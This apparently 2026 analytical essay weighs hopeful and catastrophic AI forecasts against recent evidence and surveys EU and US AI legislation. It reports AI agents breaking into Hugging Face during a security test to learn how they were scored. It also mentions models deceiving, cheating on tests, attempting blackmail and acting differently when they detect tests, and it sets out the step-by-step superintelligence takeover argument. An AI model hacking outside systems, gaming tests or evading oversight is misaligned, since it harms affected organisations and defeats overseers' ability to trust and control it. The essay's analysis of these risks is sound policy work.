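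A fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas an AI agent can also plan and carry out the rest of the attack, so the comparison is incomplete. Agents may also attack without an attacker's instructions, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Most of their safeguards therefore apply at deployment, too late to prevent harm by an agent that escapes from a test. Tighter limits on access might have stopped the break-in. They recommend this kind of control, but the episode makes it look harder than they had suggested.

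Resilience also depends on the institutions whose slowness is in question. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices would have to strengthen their defences, with money and coordination from central government. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the American government has neglected this work, partly because it has been weakened by decades of added procedure and veto points. Narayanan told Mounk that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the effects of social media, and that they would have to respond faster to AI. Slow diffusion may give governments decades to deal with changes in work, but by the essay's estimate, holding back a dangerous capability gives a hospital only a few months to prepare.

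## How forecasts of salvation and catastrophe stand against the evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against both the forecast that AI will cure most diseases within a decade or so and the forecast that it will kill everyone. Both concern AI far more capable than any that existed in 2026, so that year's events could not confirm or refute either. But there is now some evidence about the earlier steps that each forecast depends on.

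### A century of medicine in a decade

The best-known hopeful forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, fifteen months before his essay on AI's dangers. He predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of being developed. In that time, medicine might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He was describing what might happen "if everything goes right".

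Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he expects slow experiments to hold some research back. Progress may also stall where useful data do not exist, or where laws and habits limit what people will do. He thinks AI will find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing some animal studies with better laboratory tests.

His case for a tenfold acceleration rests on how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than money. Some discoveries could have come much earlier; biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Many are also independent, so AI scientists could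 pursue hundreds at once. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

This is a plausible argument about tools, but his predictions about disease go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year. Another hundred years at that rate would reduce them by 87 percent, and the 95 percent reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years. He also calls a second doubling of the lifespan "on trend", since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But most of that increase came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. That gain cannot be repeated, so another doubling would require slowing ageing.

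### Claude's enzyme and OpenAI's theorems

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had led the discovery of a new enzyme system. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, who work for the company, described the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, and Amodei wrote that it might be a new way to edit genes.

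Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but they had shared drafts and analyses with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre acknowledged that he could not show Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that its scientists had guided the search more closely than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the search was guided. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic accepted that earlier researchers had identified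 the enzyme itself, and claimed only the discovery of the repeats beside it.

If the search was independent, the dispute partly supports Amodei, because the agents found in a day something that specialists had considered worth years of study. But nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit anything. It is about as well understood as CRISPR was in 1987, when Japanese researchers noticed strange repeats in a bacterium's DNA and could not explain them.

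The results in mathematics are stronger. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the mathematicians who advised on the release had not endorsed the answers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. OpenAI also did not publish its prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician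 at MIT, advised treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others could repeat them.

Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the problem they care about. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

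The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is excellent evidence that AI can contribute to the most difficult research, but not that it can work as a fully autonomous scientist, because Alpöge chose the approach. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointing out that no human yet fully understood the proof. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to understand. Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks proofs, and can find out whether a drug works only by giving it to people.

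### From discovery to patients

Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene editor in 2012, and British regulators approved the first treatment based on it eleven years later, for two inherited blood diseases. More talented biologists might have found the tool sooner, but they could have done much less to shorten the years of trials.

Drugs designed with AI have run into the same delay. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design a molecule, now called rentosertib, to treat a deadly scarring of the lungs. This work took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. Results from a trial of 71 patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

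Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, got further. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced success in phase 3, the large trials that regulators usually require before approval. Whether it counts as designed by AI depends on the definition, because its developers relied heavily on physics simulation software as well as on machine learning.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in about nine months. But those trials were also quick because the virus was spreading widely, so enough unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, researchers would have to wait years for people to fall ill, unless regulators accepted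 an early biological sign instead. Amodei sees the same difficulty with drugs against ageing.

Suppose AI produced major discoveries steadily for ten years, and each took six years to test. By the end of the decade, only discoveries from the first four years would have reached patients. So even if Amodei is right about the pace of laboratory discovery, he could be wrong by most of a decade about when people stop dying of these diseases.

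Some harmful discoveries need no such testing. In early December 2026, American security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, make the best-known case for catastrophe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, every human being will die. The argument has five main steps:

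1. Developers do not design an AI model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and they do not understand the result.
2. This process gives AI goals that differ from the ones its developers wanted. Natural selection similarly favoured people who liked sugar for its energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners without calories.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials and less interference. A superintelligence would therefore take what people need to live, even if it bore them no ill will.
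4. It would win. Nobody can predict how, just as a beginner who plays a chess program can predict the result but not the moves.
5. There would be no second attempt, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, and they think this would prevent the catastrophe.

Few experts dispute the first step. Amodei himself compares training an AI model to growing something rather than building it. The second step has gained support, since models have deceived people, cheated in tests and attempted blackmail in experiments. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. This shows that current agents can take harmful actions nobody requested when those actions seem useful for a task, but not that they have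 ambitions that carry over from one task to the next or that they could keep running without the people who maintain their computers.

Amodei objects mainly to the third step, which he thinks rests on a tidy argument about incentives rather than proof, and assumes that an AI system would single-mindedly pursue one coherent goal. He reads Anthropic's research as suggesting that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He still finds a more moderate version plausible, because models behave strangely in many ways and some of this behaviour may turn out to be persistent, coherent and destructive. He also expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks, which may weaken his objection.

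The fourth step moves too quickly from defeat to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and some might adapt to an unprecedented disaster. An argument for extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene, survive or recover. They treat permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can no longer influence their future, as a separate outcome. It could happen gradually, without a decisive battle, as people delegate more decisions. The comparison with chess also assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. A good player can beat the best program if the program starts without its queen and rooks, and an AI system without money, access or machines would also have a handicap. People are reducing that handicap by giving agents more access.

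The fifth step makes the forecast hard to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the case for catastrophe cannot be checked against evidence. There is some justification for treating bad behaviour by today's models as a warning about superintelligence while holding that their good behaviour proves nothing about it, though this may seem unfair. A bridge that sags under a car will not hold a lorry, but one that holds a car might still collapse under a lorry. Even so, continued good behaviour as models become more capable should reduce worry, just as watching a bridge hold heavier and heavier loads would, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave little room for this.

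Long arguments are also uncertain because moderate disagreements about each step can produce large disagreements about the conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six steps and gave each a probability of between 40 and 95 percent, assuming that the earlier steps had occurred. Multiplying these gave a chance of about 5 percent that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The result would be 26 percent if every step were given a probability of 80 percent, and 74 percent if every step were given 95 percent.

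Multiplying the probabilities along one path to catastrophe can also understate a real danger if there are other paths. The hopeful forecast also depends on several steps all succeeding. If AI has an 80 percent chance of matching the best biologists, and the same chance of each of speeding up experiments, shortening trials and getting treatments to patients, the chance of all four is 41 percent.

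### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

AI could contribute to a catastrophe without having goals of its own, for instance by helping a terrorist make a virus. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in summer 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use AI models.

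Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a doubling in the completion rate.

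Models have improved since. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a report on their abilities and risks, warned that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns experts with resources, whereas the trial concerned beginners. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of beginners using 2026 models.

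Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, they synthesised nearly 300, of which 16 worked. A mixture of these viruses stopped bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the designs were based on. The method could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. It is also an early version of the skill that people worried about engineered pandemics fear most, although a virus that infects people would be much harder to design and test.

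### The dispute over "doomerism"

Critics of both forecasts often call them religious. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises a 2016 talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He compared it to string theory, saying that both are enjoyable to think about but impossible to test by experiment. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Henry Farrell likened the quarrel between AI's enthusiasts and its doomsayers to a religious schism. He recalled the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint.

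In 2024 Amodei criticised AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. In 2026 he warned against "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable or, more broadly, thinking about AI's risks in a quasi-religious way. He wrote that some of the least sensible commentators became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. In his view this made a backlash inevitable, after which many politicians lost interest in the risks.

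Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* replies that Amodei misdescribes people who are more worried than he is, sometimes to the point of attacking a straw man. Mowshowitz considers "quasi-religious" an insult that helps people dismiss an argument without answering it. He argues that any accurate forecast about very powerful AI would sound like science fiction. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, but concedes that worried people made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause.

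Mowshowitz is right about the label. A forecast's resemblance to religion may help explain its appeal, but doesn't affect whether it is true. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't believe doom is inevitable, since they wrote their book to prevent it. Mowshowitz is less fair when he says that Amodei does not engage with the arguments. That is true of the passage on doomerism, but later in the same essay Amodei sets out the argument that AI will seek power and explains why he doubts it. Neither man offers much evidence about what caused the backlash. Cegłowski's complaint about experiments is at least partly out of date, because researchers now regularly test whether AI agents deceive people or exceed their instructions.

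### Dates and interests

A forecast with no firm date is hard to check. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and the forecast he made in January 2026 was just as open-ended. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the timing. In November Mowshowitz's *AI #195* suggested that superintelligent AI researchers might appear within a year, and added, "We also might not." These forecasts are honest about uncertainty, but almost nothing that happens could prove them wrong. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reported a more useful forecast, in which 58 percent of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027, though somebody would still have to decide which discoveries count.

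Most of the forecasters also benefit from being believed. Amodei runs a company whose shares began trading in the same week as the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *AI #192* observes that Anthropic's filing for investors differed from its other rhetoric. Barnett and colleagues run Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so they have a commercial reason to dismiss the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares were promoting a book, and their institute depends on donors who share their fears. These interests are a reason to look for independent checks, but they do not show that anyone is wrong. The Riemann proof, for example, was correct even though the timing of its announcement looked suspicious.

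### The spread of expert forecasts

Surveys avoid relying on a few prominent people, but they show wide disagreement.

| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3 percent |
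| Superforecasters, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Year of artificial general intelligence, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Year of artificial general intelligence, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, July 2026 | Date of the first general AI system | October 2032 |

The first row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The next four come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares specialists with superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term forecasts. Different definitions explain part of the gap between the dates. The institute's 2026 panel had to imagine AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

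None of these groups has a record of correct predictions about extinction, and success at forecasting a year or two ahead may not carry over to forecasting a century ahead. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI's progress. That is a reason to expect powerful AI before 2050, but not by itself to think it more likely to kill everyone.

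### Why the answer need not lie in the middle

Amodei's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears could both be overconfident without AI turning out moderately well. A catastrophe that is not nearly certain could still have a 10 percent chance of happening, which would be an extraordinary risk. A position also does not become more likely because it lies between two others. Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of claiming this kind of middle ground, although Amodei does give other reasons for his view.

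The two forecasts are also compatible. Both assume that AI becomes extremely capable, and the same system might cure diseases and later escape control. In the 2023 survey, 68 percent of researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of them still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has an even chance of reaching the level Amodei describes within twenty years. Suppose also that if it does, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, a 50 percent chance of enormous benefits and a 30 percent chance of a moderate outcome, and that if it does not, the outcome is moderate. Overall, the chance of a moderate outcome is 65 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. But most of that 65 percent comes from the possibility that AI falls short. If AI did reach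 that level, the chance of a moderate outcome would fall to 30 percent and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 20 percent.

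## AI legislation in Europe and the United States

Legislators have had to write rules for AI without knowing which of these forecasts is right. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The United States still has no comparable federal law, although several states have passed their own AI laws.

### How the AI Act took shape

The Commission's draft regulated AI by what people use it for. It banned a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the Parliament and the member states had agreed on a text. The same model could now be used to write poems or screen job applications, so lawmakers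 could no longer regulate it by its use alone.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models to the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European companies, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

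| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on rules for general-purpose models | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
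| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | 87 |

When enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Her claim is only partly true because the original proposal did not include the rules she was about to enforce, although the slow procedure gave lawmakers time to add them.

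### Sixty-three months of progress

About 63 months passed between the proposal of the EU AI Act and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. In that time, AI's time horizon would grow about 500-fold if it doubled every 7 months (9 doublings), and more than 50,000-fold if it doubled every 4 months (about 16 doublings).

METR's measurements fall between the two. Interpolating between its figures for 2019 and 2023 gives a time horizon of about half a minute in April 2021. The best model it tested in March 2026 had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, an increase of about 11 doublings.

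These numbers measure how far the technology moved while officials prepared the Act, not whether the Act failed. The ban on social scoring applies however capable the program is, and an employer can reject applicants unfairly with a crude program or a sophisticated one. Lawmakers also revised the text during that time. The rules for general-purpose models date from December 2023, 32 months before enforcement, which is about five doublings at the slower rate and eight at the faster one.

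The 63 months are also not comparable with the response times in the other cases, because they are counted from the Commission's proposal and not from an expert warning. One reasonable starting point is May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first binding duties on these models came 26 months later, and the power to enforce them came 38 months later. Other writers had warned of the danger much earlier, but few legislators took notice.

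### A threshold that ages

The date of drafting matters most when a rule describes the technology itself. The AI Act sets its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". Lawmakers chose to identify these models by the amount of calculation used in training, which a company can estimate before it finishes the model. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). When negotiators settled on this number, outside experts thought that GPT-4 and at most a few other models exceeded it.

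Growth in computing power has since made the threshold too low. If the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, they became about 55 times as large in the 32 months before enforcement, so models well behind the leaders now exceed it. Better algorithms have also made the threshold too high. If they cut the computing needed for a given performance to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 took only about 5 × 10²³ by August 2026. A company could therefore build a model as capable as the ones that worried the negotiators and stay well below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a further problem for any such threshold. Developers have improved models partly by letting them use more computing power when answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

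The Act's drafters foresaw some of this. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also designate a model below the threshold, but someone has to identify the model first. As of July 2025, the Commission planned to brief governments on an update that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

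The power to update the threshold resembles governments' power to make adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol requires a reassessment at least every four years, while Article 51 sets no date for one, so the threshold could become outdated even though the procedure for changing it is quick.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The Act originally scheduled most high-risk duties for 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards that turned general requirements into specific tests in order to comply, and governments had to appoint supervisory authorities, but both the standards and the appointments were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites these delays as the reason for moving the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

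According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The same institutions needed just over eight months for the amendment and 39 for the Act itself, though changing a date is easier than writing a new law.

A company that lawfully puts an AI system on the market before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling it indefinitely without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A later start date therefore exempts more systems.

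The Omnibus also tightened the law. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X and its AI tool Grok in January, after such images spread on X. Lawmakers responded to the scandal with a ban in less than a year. The investigation relied on an older law, the Digital Services Act, which gave victims some protection in the meantime.

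### What enforcement has produced

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

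So far the Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several unidentified Chinese firms had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

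The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their AI agents attacked outside computers during tests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected Europe and what the companies have changed. Campaigners have urged it to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. A unit of 36 people can independently check only a small part of those declarations.

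It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes the test environment and affects the European market. The companies may challenge this reading in court, and if they win, regulators could have to wait until a dangerous model is on the market before acting.

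Still, the law seems to have had some effect before anyone could impose a fine. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said in late July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The law's duties had applied for almost a year by then, but the companies may also have reported the incidents to protect their reputations.

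American pressure gives the Commission a reason to hesitate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". Four months without a major penalty is not yet evidence of weakness, because the first large fine under Europe's data protection law came about eight months after that law began to apply.

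### California and the states that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the most ambitious American attempt yet to regulate advanced AI. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

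Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise the alarm. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like SB 1047, the law covers only the largest models, so that limit was probably not Newsom's main objection to the earlier bill. But SB 53 omits the earlier bill's audit and shutdown requirements, and AI companies had fought SB 1047 hard.

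New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers addressed the subject in SB 315. A bill in Congress would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois a federal matter, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### Congress and the argument over who should regulate

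Much of the debate in Congress has been about preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. Supporters say companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules, while opponents fear that Congress will block state laws and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to put preemption into a defence bill also failed.

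President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws with a December 2025 executive order that told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

That month two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft that offered each side something. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and let independent auditors inspect them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. These requirements would also expire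 after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider an ageing rule, but it could also leave nothing in force, as happened with New START.

The draft's sponsors split it into eleven bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The science committee cleared the bills assigned to it in July, but none of them had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

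Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, and she may proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, describes several competing proposals:

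| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders | A ban on recursive self-improvement |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A working off switch for the largest developers' most powerful models |
| Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government-assigned testers before release, incident reports, and liability for foreseeable injuries |
| Mark Kelly | Official hazard levels for AI, with safeguards for each level, published within six months |

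None of these proposals had become law by the start of December, and some were only outlines. The federal government relied on voluntary testing and on the White House accord, a set of unenforceable promises that company heads signed in September. Kornbluh, who campaigns for stricter rules, puts the federal testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

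### The evidence dilemma

Some of this hesitation is defensible. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on advice from more than 100 experts, describe an "evidence dilemma": AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may allow serious harm to occur first.

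Collingridge described a similar choice in 1980, but he assumed that people who waited would learn what the technology does. With AI, people who wait may learn only what older models did. For example, companies had released more capable models by the time the results of the 2025 trial with laboratory beginners appeared. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently afterwards.

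The dilemma is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against all regulation. A duty to report incidents places little burden on a company if AI turns out to be safe, and it gives lawmakers the evidence they need to decide whether to do more. On this view, SB 53 is a reasonable law if someone acts on the reports, but it is less adequate if the first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

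In July 2026 a scientific panel set up by the United Nations published a preliminary report on AI. According to *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026), the panel found that policymakers were struggling to keep up with the technology, called for better safeguards, and described AI as neither inherently good nor bad. The finding supports the claim that law lags behind technology, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why.

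### Explaining the delay

Slow procedure is a good explanation for Europe's late rules on high-risk AI, because companies could hardly follow unfinished standards. But delay also suited industry, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Procedure matters in Congress too, where a bill can fail in any of several committees. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take over part of their work.

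However, the same institutions have acted quickly when enough people agreed. European lawmakers passed the Omnibus in about eight months, and SB 53 took effect a year after its sponsor introduced it. The 99 to 1 vote shows that senators could agree to reject a proposal, but they have not agreed on a federal rule.

A lack of political will therefore explains more of the American delay. Trump has opposed most binding rules, and many members of Congress have been unwilling to regulate an industry they hope will outcompete China's. European leaders also have mixed aims. At a meeting of senior officials in September, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI outlined ways to profit from the technology while others raised safety concerns, according to Satariano and Kang in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*.

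The new Congress will be an imperfect test of this explanation, because even a majority that wants a law could fail to pass one. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and about 259 in the House, where overriding a presidential veto takes 290 if every member votes.

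Reasonable caution is the most convincing explanation for part of the early delay. If Europe had finished the AI Act in 2022, the Act would have had no proper rules for models like those behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers could have added them later, but the Omnibus shows that reopening the Act also gives companies a chance to weaken it. Caution may also explain part of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, although its influence is hard to separate from that of the lobbying against the bill. Caution cannot explain the Commission's failure to update the computing threshold, because waiting only keeps an outdated rule in force.

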